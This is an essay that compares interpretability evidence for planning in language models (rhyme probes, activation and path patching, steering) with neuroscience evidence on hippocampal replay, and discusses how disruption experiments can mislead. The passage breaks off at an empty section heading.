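*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies a two-part test for planning to Gemma-2-2B. First, a feature must encode a future token, meaning the token is among those it promotes most. Second, subtracting the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the text. A feature that promotes the future token but has an effect only immediately before it counts as improvisation.

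Given the rabbit couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed both parts of the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined cues from the sound of "grab it" and from words suggesting compulsion. The researchers examined enough features to account for at least 60% of the model's prediction, so there could still be a plan in the part they didn't account for. But unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, this model produced a good rhyme without any detectable plan.

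On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma and then an instruction to sort by element 1. A feature that promoted "1" was already active before the comma. When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and the instruction, and the program failed.

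This is plausibly a case of planning, but the test is less strict than it looks. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is nowhere to put the "1", so its disappearance follows from the change to the next token. A feature that helped to produce the comma for some other reason would also pass this test. A more convincing test would be to inject a different number and see whether the model sorts by that element. The researchers do exclude cases where the future token already appears in the prompt or the edit produces nonsense.

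They also compared the model with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base version solved the problems that required only improvisation, but did worse on those that involved planning. Maar and colleagues similarly found stronger signs of planning in instruction-trained models. Hanna and Ameisen offer a possible reason. During basic training, a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Training on text the model has written itself, as in reinforcement learning, may create more pressure to plan. If so, results from base models and from small models with light training could underestimate how much current systems plan.

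### Events later in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked much further ahead and tested decoding and steering separately. Four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. An event could have more than one label. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events.

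The probes beat a baseline that used only the usual frequency of each label, for at least four events ahead in every model. To help with the problem in Dong and colleagues' work, Jung and colleagues also trained the same kind of predictor on numerical summaries of the story so far, produced by a separate model that had no access to the writer's activations. The probes reliably beat these text-based predictors only for the next event. The text alone can give clues to later events. For example, a reader who knows that two friends have quarrelled can predict that a reconciliation is more likely, without knowing what the writer has in mind.

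To steer the models, the researchers took the direction that a probe used to predict a change in a relationship and added it to the activations at every token from the start of the story. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction raised the share of relationship changes by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. In Gemma-4-31B, the model whose future events were easiest to decode, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share, and many of the stories broke down.

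Even the success in OLMo is only indirect evidence of a plan. It required an edit 16 times as large as the typical variation along that direction, far beyond what the model would normally produce. The edit also changed the other kinds of event. Because it continued throughout the story, it may have nudged each sentence towards relationships as the model wrote it, without any plan for later events. To test for a plan, researchers could change the activations only at the end of one event, much as *Where's the Plan?* replaces the state at a single position in a couplet.

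## Which downstream cells or layers read the plan?

In two language models, researchers have traced parts of the route by which a decoded rhyme reaches the next line, but nobody has traced a particular replayed path from a rat's hippocampus to the cells that act on it. In the closest experiment in waking rats, the animals learned badly when experimenters inhibited the prefrontal cortex just after ripples. This area at the front of the brain contributes to choice and short-term memory.

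A plan can guide action only if downstream cells or layers take it as input. An experimenter's decoder may use information that no later component receives. For example, a network's state might consist of two activations, h₁ and h₂, with the plan only in h₁. If every later component computes its output from h₂ alone, a probe can decode the plan perfectly from h₁, but editing h₁ will not change the network's output. In the language model Gemma-3-27B, each layer has 5,376 activations for every token. A probe can use them all, but a later component may respond to only a few combinations of them, or take no input from that token.

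A replay decoder can combine activity from up to several hundred cells, but a prefrontal neuron can use only the signals that reach it, directly or through other areas.

### A rhyme at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* tested whether language models use the rhyme that a probe can decode at the end of a couplet's first line. The researchers studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They had another model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each of the 14 models write its own. They trained probes to predict the last word of each new line from the activations at earlier tokens.

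The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better in the largest model of each family. They also did better than probes on the first words of the second line, although those words are closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma-3 models, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion.

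To test whether the models used this information, the researchers patched activations between pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the state at one token in the "fright" run with the state from the "fear" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs and generated 20 completions for each.

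In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the rhyme word worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The model apparently moves information about the rhyme from the word to the line break at about that depth.

No other model did this. The table gives the share of completions with the new rhyme when the researchers patched all layers at once.

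| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, patching the rhyme word was still effective in late layers, when the line break already carried the original rhyme. The words of the second line must therefore have taken the rhyme directly from the rhyme word. The decodable rhyme at the line break looks like a by-product, as in chooser B, and may be there simply because the line break attends to the word before it.

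A general disturbance is unlikely to explain the successful patches, because the new rhyme almost never appeared when the researchers replaced the state at the rhyme word with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Steering, which they tested on more couplets, gave the same contrast between the three largest models. Size alone cannot explain this contrast, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The researchers leave the cause open. Their patching prompts supplied the first three words of the second line, so the patching results concern the choice of rhyme, not whether the line's opening words prepare for it.

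### Path patching

The researchers then asked how the rhyme gets to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Tokens exchange information through attention heads, of which each layer has many. At token i, a head produces

output_i = ∑_j a_ij v_j,

where v_j is the information it takes from token j and the weights a_ij add up to 1. If a head at the line break gives the rhyme word a weight of 0.99, nearly all its output comes from that word. The model adds the output of every head to the token's state, so patching the whole state replaces all their contributions at once.

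Patching single heads at the line break had no measurable effect. The researchers therefore ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word, and patched the top few together. Patching up to three did almost nothing, but patching five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time, so testing only one head at a time would have missed this route. When fewer heads were patched, the others probably still supplied enough information to preserve the original rhyme.

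In this test, the heads' replacement outputs came from a run on the other first line, so they could include information that had reached the line break by another route. Two-stage path patching is stricter:

1. Run the model on the line ending in "fright", but replace the state at that word with the state from "fear". Record what the five heads then produce at the line break.
2. Run the model on the "fright" line again and leave the rhyme word alone. At the line break, replace only the outputs of the five heads with the recorded ones.
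3. Let the model finish the second line and check which word it rhymes with.

In the second run, everything except the five heads still starts from "fright", including any direct route from that word to the second line. If the line now rhymes with "fear", the change must have come through those heads. This happened 57% of the time, compared with 63% when the researchers patched the whole state, so the five heads reproduced about 90% of the effect. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching the feed-forward layers, the other main type of component, which process each token separately.

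Sets of five to nine heads produced the new rhyme 44% to 57% of the time, which is 70% to 90% of the full effect. The 90% figure is approximate because it is based on five pairs of lines and its uncertainty interval extends past 100%.

These five heads read the rhyme word and write to the line break, which shows how the plan gets there but not what reads it afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that the state at the line break might influence the model only when they insert it artificially. They could test this by patching the rhyme word while holding the five heads at their original outputs. If the second line kept its original rhyme, it would mean that the model normally depends on this route, while a switch would mean that the rhyme information can reach the second line another way.

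### From the line break to the next words

Maar and colleagues found components that read the rhyme in a different model, Gemma2 9B. They steered the model at the line break and looked for the places in the second line where its word choice changed most. In one example, the first line ended in "brick" and the second began "And stood for years, enduring". Steering changed the model's likely continuation from "every trick" to "sun and rain".

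Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, carried most of this change. Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering but gave these heads the outputs they would have had under steering. They then compared the scores (logits) of the first words of the two continuations, "sun" and "every". If D is the score for "sun" minus the score for "every", the share of the steering effect that the heads restored is

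(D_patched − D_unsteered) / (D_steered − D_unsteered).

In this couplet, D was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering, and 4.61 with only the two heads patched. Patching the heads therefore restored 7.21 of the 8.08 points that steering added, or 89%. Across four couplets, this share ranged from 59% to 93%. Feed-forward layers then turned the rhyme into particular words.

The patch changed words that come before the rhyme, so the two heads do more than supply the final word. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but make a significant difference only at certain points, usually near the second line's end. They attend to the rhyme word as well as the line break. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information about the rhyme therefore reaches the heads directly from the word, which would explain why steering at the line break works slightly less well than steering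 at the word. The model would then have a backup, like chooser C.

This result comes from only four couplets, and the researchers picked points where steering had a large effect. When the model answered questions instead of writing verse, these heads contributed little and a different head seemed important, so a readout found in one task may not apply to another. Still, the result is more precise than that of Hanna and Ameisen's frozen-feature test in the "accountant" task, which did not isolate one route.

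### Prefrontal activity during ripples

Most evidence on the readout of replay in rats comes from recording two brain areas at once. Jadhav, Rothschild and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinated Excitation and Inhibition of Prefrontal Ensembles*, recorded from six rats learning either the W-track or a Y-shaped track on which a sound indicated the correct arm. Of 312 prefrontal neurons, 18% fired more during waking ripples and 17% fired less. CA1 activity peaked 54 milliseconds after a ripple began. The prefrontal response was strongest later, at 84 milliseconds in the inhibited cells and 100 in the excited ones.

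The prefrontal response also depended on which hippocampal cells were active. Jadhav and colleagues examined 713 pairs of one CA1 neuron and one ripple-responsive prefrontal neuron. In 16% of the pairs, the two cells' firing was correlated from one ripple to the next, compared with about 5% in shuffled data. Pairs that fired in similar parts of the track tended to fire together during ripples, and they found no sign of this coordination during the rest before the day's task. Similarity in spatial firing was only weakly correlated with firing together during ripples (0.20 for excited prefrontal cells and 0.36 for inhibited ones), accounting for about 4% and 13% of the variation between pairs.

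The delay between the two areas suggests that the signal travels from the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex, but does not prove it. Most of the hippocampal recordings came from a part with few direct connections to the prefrontal cortex, so any signal probably passed through other areas. The cortex can also influence the hippocampus. *A cortical-hippocampal-cortical loop of information processing during memory consolidation* (Rothschild and Frank, 2016) found that, in sleeping rats, activity in the auditory cortex preceded ripples and predicted what the hippocampus then represented. A cortical area could therefore help select a replay and then respond to it.

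Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019) later connected the joint activity to the rat's choice in *Awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay mediates spatial learning and decision making*. They recorded from both areas while six rats learned the W-track in a single day. In the centre arm, 38% of forward replays followed the path the rat was about to take and 32% followed the alternative. The difference was not statistically significant, and hippocampal replay alone did not predict the choice.

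The two areas together were more informative. Shin and colleagues measured the correlations between hippocampal and prefrontal firing while the rat ran each path, then compared them with the correlations during each replay. When the hippocampus replayed the path the rat went on to take, the correlations matched that path better than the alternative. When it replayed the other path, there was no such difference. For future paths, the effect appeared only in later sessions, once the rats were performing well.

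Shin and colleagues propose that the hippocampus presents the available paths and the prefrontal cortex helps to select one. But the rat might already have chosen a path and stored that choice in the prefrontal cortex, whose cells would then join more strongly in replays of that path. Shin and colleagues say that selectively disrupting the prefrontal part of the joint replay could test their interpretation.

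Their recordings from the outer arms show why predicting a rat's path is poor evidence that downstream cells read the replay. Forward replay there favoured the path the rat was about to take by 44% to 27%, and came to predict it as the rats learned. The comparison is easier there because the alternative path back to the centre starts in the other outer arm. Yet disrupting ripples on the W-track did not impair the return to the centre. It did impair the choice of outer arm, where replay failed to predict the rats' path.

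More recent recordings also cast doubt on whether the prefrontal cortex gets its choice from ripples. Den Bakker and Kloosterman (2025), in *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning*, found that prefrontal neurons predicted the upcoming choice on a maze, but that responding to ripples was not the main factor in this. The published reviews were sceptical, and one reviewer pointed out that if the decoding used only periods of running faster than 15 centimetres a second, it left out the pauses in which ripples occur.

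### Other possible readers

Many areas besides the prefrontal cortex respond to ripples. *Breathing coordinates cortico-hippocampal dynamics in mice during offline states* reports that ripples increased firing in about 14% of the main prefrontal neurons and 69% of cells in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. *Inhibition is a prevalent mode of activity in the neocortex* (Karimi Abadchi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) reports widespread inhibition in the mouse cortex around waking ripples. However, a cell can respond to a ripple without distinguishing one replayed path from another.

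Some evidence from the striatum does concern the content of replay. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, recorded from three rats that had learned how often each arm of a maze gave a reward. During rest afterwards, the hippocampal and striatal cells that reactivated together most strongly were those that had fired as the rat approached an arm where it expected a reward. The striatum might therefore use replay to update the value of each arm, which would help with later choices but is different from reading a plan for the next move.

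In people, the response may relate more to uncertainty than to a particular future. In *Human hippocampal ripples tune cortical responses based on predicted uncertainty*, Frank, Moratti and colleagues (2026) recorded from 17 patients with epilepsy while they matched coloured shapes. Ripples were more frequent before a shape appeared when the sequence was harder to predict, and they were related to how the visual cortex then responded to surprising shapes. The researchers did not decode which shape a patient expected.

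The hippocampus and prefrontal cortex do not always coordinate. Klee, Souza and Battaglia (2021), in *Learning differentially shapes prefrontal and hippocampal activity during classical conditioning*, found no coordinated activity between single cells or groups of cells in the two areas during waking ripples. Their mice were learning to lick in response to sounds and had no route to choose, so the coordination may depend on the task. The prefrontal cortex also replays sequences of its own. *Replay of Behavioral Sequences in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Rule Switching* (2020) found that these sequences represented a rat's progress from start to goal. Such a sequence could look the same for two different maze arms, so it need not be a copy of the hippocampal path.

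### Acting on the link

To test whether rats need the prefrontal response to ripples, experimenters have to block that response without disrupting the ripples themselves. *Sharp-wave-ripple-associated activity in the medial prefrontal cortex supports spatial rule switching* (2023) reports such an experiment, in which rats learned three sequences of alternating visits on a three-arm maze. During learning, the experimenters inhibited the prefrontal cortex either directly after ripples or after a random delay. The same rats alternated correctly less often, and repeated unsuccessful choices more, when the inhibition came directly after ripples than when it was delayed.

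The delayed condition makes it unlikely that inhibition in general caused the errors. Because the intervention targeted the prefrontal cortex, the result is also evidence that a specific area outside the hippocampus matters at these moments, which the ripple-disruption experiments could not provide. But the inhibition stopped whatever the prefrontal cortex was doing, including its response to signals from elsewhere. Ripples are common when a rat stops for a reward, so the prefrontal cortex might have been evaluating the last trip without using the replayed path. The rats were also still learning, so the result does not distinguish an effect on learning from an effect on choice.

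A stronger test would combine this method with artificially lengthened ripples, which improved outbound choices on the W-track. If inhibiting the prefrontal cortex immediately after these ripples removed the benefit but delayed inhibition did not, the benefit would have to depend on prefrontal activity just after the ripples.

In sleep, researchers have strengthened the link instead of blocking it. In a 2016 experiment, rats explored two objects too briefly to remember their positions the next day. While the rats slept, the experimenters detected ripples and stimulated the cortex to produce a delta wave, during which most cortical neurons briefly fall silent. An oscillation called a spindle often followed. In natural sleep, delta waves and spindles tend to follow ripples. In the control condition, the stimulation produced just as many delta waves and spindles but came too late to coordinate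 them with ripples.

When the stimulation had been coordinated with ripples, the nine rats noticed the next day that one object had moved. They performed at chance after delayed stimulation, as did six rats stimulated at random times. Prefrontal neurons also responded more to the task after the coordinated stimulation. Ripples were equally frequent in the coordinated and delayed conditions, so the timing between the two areas must have made the difference.

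This is good evidence that communication between hippocampus and cortex helps memories last, but it does not show what information passed between them. The stimulation followed ripples regardless of what the hippocampus was replaying, and the rats had only one recent arrangement of objects to remember. According to Inserm, the French medical research institute, the team next planned to study what happens when there are several memories to keep.

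Later work from the same laboratory targeted specific cortical cells. Todorova and Zugaro, in *Isolated cortical computations during delta waves support memory consolidation*, found that some neurons stay active during delta waves, including cells involved in learning a spatial task. According to Sleep Review's *How memories stabilize during sleep*, the experimenters then triggered delta waves to isolate either the neurons associated with hippocampal reactivation or random ones. The rats remembered the task the next day when the isolated neurons were those associated with reactivation. This suggests that particular cortical cells matter, though for storing a memory rather than choosing a path.

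### How close do these experiments come to path patching?

Path patching inserts chosen content, limits the change to one route and leaves everything else unchanged. The animal experiments only partly meet these conditions.

| Experiment | Content chosen by the experimenter | Part of the route affected |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching in Gemma-3-27B | A particular rhyme | Five heads at the line break |
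| Prefrontal inhibition after ripples | None | One whole area, whatever its inputs |
| Coordinated stimulation in sleep | None | Activity across the cortex |
| Isolating cortical cells in sleep | None directly, but cells linked to reactivation | A selected group of cortical cells |

None of these studies shows that any brain area reads a particular replayed path. The inhibition experiment comes closest for waking behaviour, but it is more like briefly switching off a whole layer of a network than patching five attention heads. Even a perfect version would test only whether the rat needs the prefrontal response, not whether that response encodes a path.

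Experimenters could make inhibition of the prefrontal cortex depend on which path the rat replays. While the rat waits at a fork, they would leave its replays intact and inhibit the prefrontal cortex immediately after replays of one arm. As a control, they would inhibit it after other replays. If the two kinds of inhibition changed the rat's choices in different ways, the prefrontal cortex would have to be responding to the replayed path and not just to the ripple.

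The timing is more favourable for blocking the prefrontal response to a replay than for deleting the replay itself. Ciliberti and colleagues' system recognised a replay after about 50 milliseconds, well before the peak of the prefrontal response that Jadhav and colleagues recorded. If the two laboratories measured time from comparable starting points, experimenters could identify the replayed path and still have at least 30 milliseconds to block most of the response to it.

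## When does a disruption experiment give the wrong answer?

A disruption experiment gives a false positive when behaviour worsens even though the animal or network does not use the plan, usually because the disruption harmed something else. It gives a false negative when behaviour stays intact even though the plan normally guides it, because something else took over or the disruption was too weak. The hypothetical choosers D and C illustrate these two mistakes, which also happen with real brains and networks.

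### Sudden silencing

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced brain areas that animals can lose permanently without losing the skill being tested. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that have learned this can still do it after losing their motor cortex. But injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely disrupted their timing and paw movements. Stimulating the area with light for just 50 milliseconds also disrupted performance. One of the injected rats later lost its motor cortex permanently, and ten days after the operation it pressed the lever as well as before.

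The same thing happened in zebra finches. The brain area Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, an area the birds need in order to sing. When Nif was inactivated with muscimol, five birds produced something like the babbling of young finches. When Nif was permanently destroyed, five birds sang almost normally as soon as they resumed singing two days later. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song, so leakage into HVC cannot explain the babbling.

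Otchy and colleagues recorded in HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, and analysed the four birds that lost more than 80% of it. These birds sang again after about an hour, but some of their songs were badly degraded, and HVC fired in a very different pattern from before. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the firing pattern by the third. The timing of the pattern recovered mostly overnight, when the birds were not practising. In a simulation, neurons that became easier to excite after losing input recovered in a similar way.

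HVC therefore seems to need its usual amount of input from Nif, but not information about the song. In Panzeri and colleagues' terms for neurons, Nif is permissive rather than instructive for adult song.

Ripple disruption might produce false positives in the same way. It replaces a strong burst from the hippocampus with up to a tenth of a second of silence, and the areas that normally receive the burst might need it for reasons unrelated to the path it represents. Experimenters cannot check this by removing ripples permanently, because no known lesion removes ripples and spares the rest of the hippocampus. They could disrupt ripples around the clock for weeks and see whether performance recovers, but a recovery would be ambiguous. An animal may recover from a lesion because the area was never directly involved or because another area has compensated, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive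 roles of brain circuits* points out. The finch result is unusually clear because each bird's own song came back without practice.

### Edits outside the normal range

In a network, the closest equivalent to sudden silencing is an edit that produces activations the network never reaches by itself. The later layers have learned to handle ordinary activations, so they may respond to these unusual ones in odd ways.

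Setting a component to zero can give the wrong answer because it can also amplify the other components. Before a language model scores the possible next words, it divides the activations by their overall size. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed an attention head from a small model, Pythia-160M, and looked at the tokens where it had contributed most. Replacing the head's output with zeros shrank the divisor on every one of these tokens, which amplified all the other components' contributions. Replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text shrank the divisor on 91% of them. With another head, zeros sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though the head had been supporting that word.

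Steering carries a similar risk. When Jung and colleagues steered one of their story-writing models, many of its stories broke down. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a stronger edit may change the target more completely but can also do more unintended damage, and then nobody knows whether the change to the target or the damage altered the behaviour.

### An effect through a dormant pathway

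Collateral damage usually makes behaviour worse, but an edit can also act through a route the network does not normally use and still produce exactly the behaviour the experimenter predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. It can arise when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component.

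Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units, with values

h = (x, 0, x),

and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Unit 3 carries the number. Unit 1 also contains it but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but dormant, because its value is always 0. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the number 1 and patches in values from a run on the number 5.

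| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 as a whole | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the sum of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. The sum of units 1 and 2 is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the patch has to add 4 to the sum. Patching along a direction changes nothing at right angles to it. Here, that means the difference between the two units stays the same, so each unit goes up by 2. Unit 2 now has a value it never takes in an ordinary run, and the output changes to 5. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the network reads the number from units 1 and 2.

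Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They gave it sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model uses the order of the two names to find the right one, and that the feed-forward layer at layer 8 contributes little. The researchers searched automatically for a direction in that layer that would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. They ran the same search on the token's whole state, to which every component adds its output. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

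| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the token's state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The token's whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

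Most of the effect of the direction in the feed-forward layer came from a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer did not help. The direction in the token's state passed both checks. The illusion can arise easily in a feed-forward layer because this one has 3,072 hidden activations and only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from those outputs. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

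### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check for a disconnected part can reject a correct explanation. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. In the copying network, everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the number, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify unit 3 as an illusion too.

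The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of about 0.45, although the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Patching along the rescaled direction gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so unit 3 passes. This contradicts a footnote in which Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse. With rescaling, however, the sum of units 1 and 2 also passes, because in a network with a single output the connected part of any direction always points the same way. The check therefore cannot separate the two explanations in the copying network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

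Wu, Geiger and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because they count flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a model often spreads a signal over several components, so three components with this much influence could together change the answer. In another experiment, on facts such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other facts. The experiment with names does not have this problem, because the researchers used new names and sentences for the test.

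The two groups disagree more fundamentally about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard these directions as facts about how a network represents things. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, where redefining the units could swap the two explanations. But they argue that redefining the units in a real model would mix components that do different jobs.

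For decoded plans, the narrower, practical question is whether the plan has its effect in ordinary runs. An edit that works by activating a dormant unit cannot show this. *Where's the Plan?* avoids this problem because it replaced a token's whole state. Edits along a probe's direction are more vulnerable to it. In the Sokoban agent, a dormant pathway probably doesn't explain why edits to the boxes' routes worked, because direct edits to the path channels worked about as well.

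### A silenced area and an intact decision

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) report a null result in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. Two monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report its direction. The experimenters recorded from area MT, which responds to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing ramps up or down as evidence for a choice accumulates. They measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the choice when the stimulus was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone looking for a decoded decision would have looked in LIP.

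The experimenters then silenced each area with muscimol. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant in 21 sessions, and did not bias the monkeys towards either target.

This null result is much stronger than most, for two reasons. First, recordings from an electrode array next to the injection confirmed in every session that the drug had silenced the neurons. Second, the monkeys also did another task in each session, in which they could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. With LIP silenced, they chose targets on the side opposite the injection about nine percentage points less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. The drug had therefore silenced enough of LIP to change at least some behaviour.

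Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas had taken over. Performance did not change within or across sessions. In six more experiments, they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, to limit help from the other half of the brain, and still found no clear effect. They concluded that the monkeys did not need LIP for these decisions, but allowed that other areas might have done the same work in parallel.

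Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, came to a different conclusion. They mapped the relevant neurons first and silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in four monkeys. In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias then faded and was nearly gone by the five-hundredth trial, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was weaker at the start of later sessions. An experimenter who averaged over whole sessions could easily have missed the bias.

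This explains how Katz and colleagues might have obtained a false negative, but it does not prove that they did. Silencing LIP had no consistent effect on the monkeys' sensitivity in the later experiment either. It mainly made them favour one side, which could mean that they neglected part of space rather than lost the evidence for their decision. The tasks also differed, and Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous motion in the earlier one may have discouraged monkeys from accumulating evidence.

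Otchy and colleagues also found a large deficit that disappeared while the area stayed silent, and they took it as a sign of harm to other areas. The two interpretations differ in whether recovery depends on practice. The finches recovered their songs without practising. Two of Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment, after their bias in the practised task had faded. This suggests that the monkeys had found another way to do the task, and that their brains had not simply adjusted to the drug. The experimenters could test this directly by injecting the drug, letting the monkey sit idle for as long as 500 trials would take, and only then starting the task.

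Silencing a second area at the same time can reveal that it serves as a backup. *Methods matter* describes the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger voluntary eye movements. Monkeys recover from the permanent loss of either area, but not of both. The amount of tissue silenced also matters. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that silencing neighbouring tissue can exaggerate a deficit, while sparing part of the target can hide one.

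### Self-repair in language models

Language models also compensate, within a single pass and without learning. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave 1,209 factual prompts to a model with 7 billion parameters and replaced one layer's output at a time with output from other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer that had been supporting the answer, a later attention layer sometimes increased its support for that answer.

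They also found later feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's score, and lower it less when an attention layer stops supporting that answer. In the middle of the network, the two kinds of response together made up for about 70% of the lost score. The researchers who first noticed such backups had suggested that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, caused them, but this model was trained without dropout.

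Rushing and Nanda measured the same thing for single attention heads, on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, or 60% of the loss. This compensation is called self-repair. It appeared in many of the later layers of models of several sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the score.

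The division by overall size may have caused 30% of this repair. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. An experimenter would underestimate the head's contribution by more than a third, even though no other component has taken over its job.

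*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that later components always oppose earlier ones by a fixed proportion. On this view, compensation is the end of that opposition when the earlier component is ablated, not a response to damage. In the example with 0.5 and 0.2, a later neuron might always subtract 0.3 when the head adds 0.5. The head's net contribution would then have been 0.2 from the start, and the ablation would have measured it correctly.

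A true backup, like chooser C's, makes ablation understate how much the network uses a decoded plan, whereas constant opposition does not. Experimenters could tell the two apart by weakening the plan in steps. If later components oppose the plan in a fixed proportion, the loss should grow steadily from the first step. If a backup starts only when the plan is missing, behaviour should get worse at first and then recover as the backup takes over.

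### What a null result needs

A null result is weaker evidence against an effect when the experiment is less likely to detect a real one. Suppose that before the experiment there is a 50% chance that rats use ripples to choose their next turn, and that the experiment has a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist. If it would detect a real effect 90% of the time, a null result lowers the chance that rats use ripples this way from 50% to about 10%. If it would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, a null result lowers that chance only to about 42%.

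The experimenter has to show that the disruption worked in the same animals and sessions, either by recording from the silenced neurons or by decoding what remains of each replay. They also need a positive control. Katz and colleagues had one in the free-choice task, but the experiment on waking rats had none.

If the comparison task depends on different neurons from the main task, even a sensitive one can wrongly suggest that the disruption was adequate. The change in the monkeys' free choices showed that the drug reached part of LIP, but it may not have reached enough of the part that matters for judging motion. The best comparison is a task that uses the same kind of plan and can't easily be solved without it. For rats, that might be finding a new route to a remembered goal when the familiar route is blocked.

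A failed edit in a network warrants the same suspicion, because its effect may have been brief, as in the Sokoban agent. A second, separately trained probe can show whether the edit changed the plan.

### Scoring an edit

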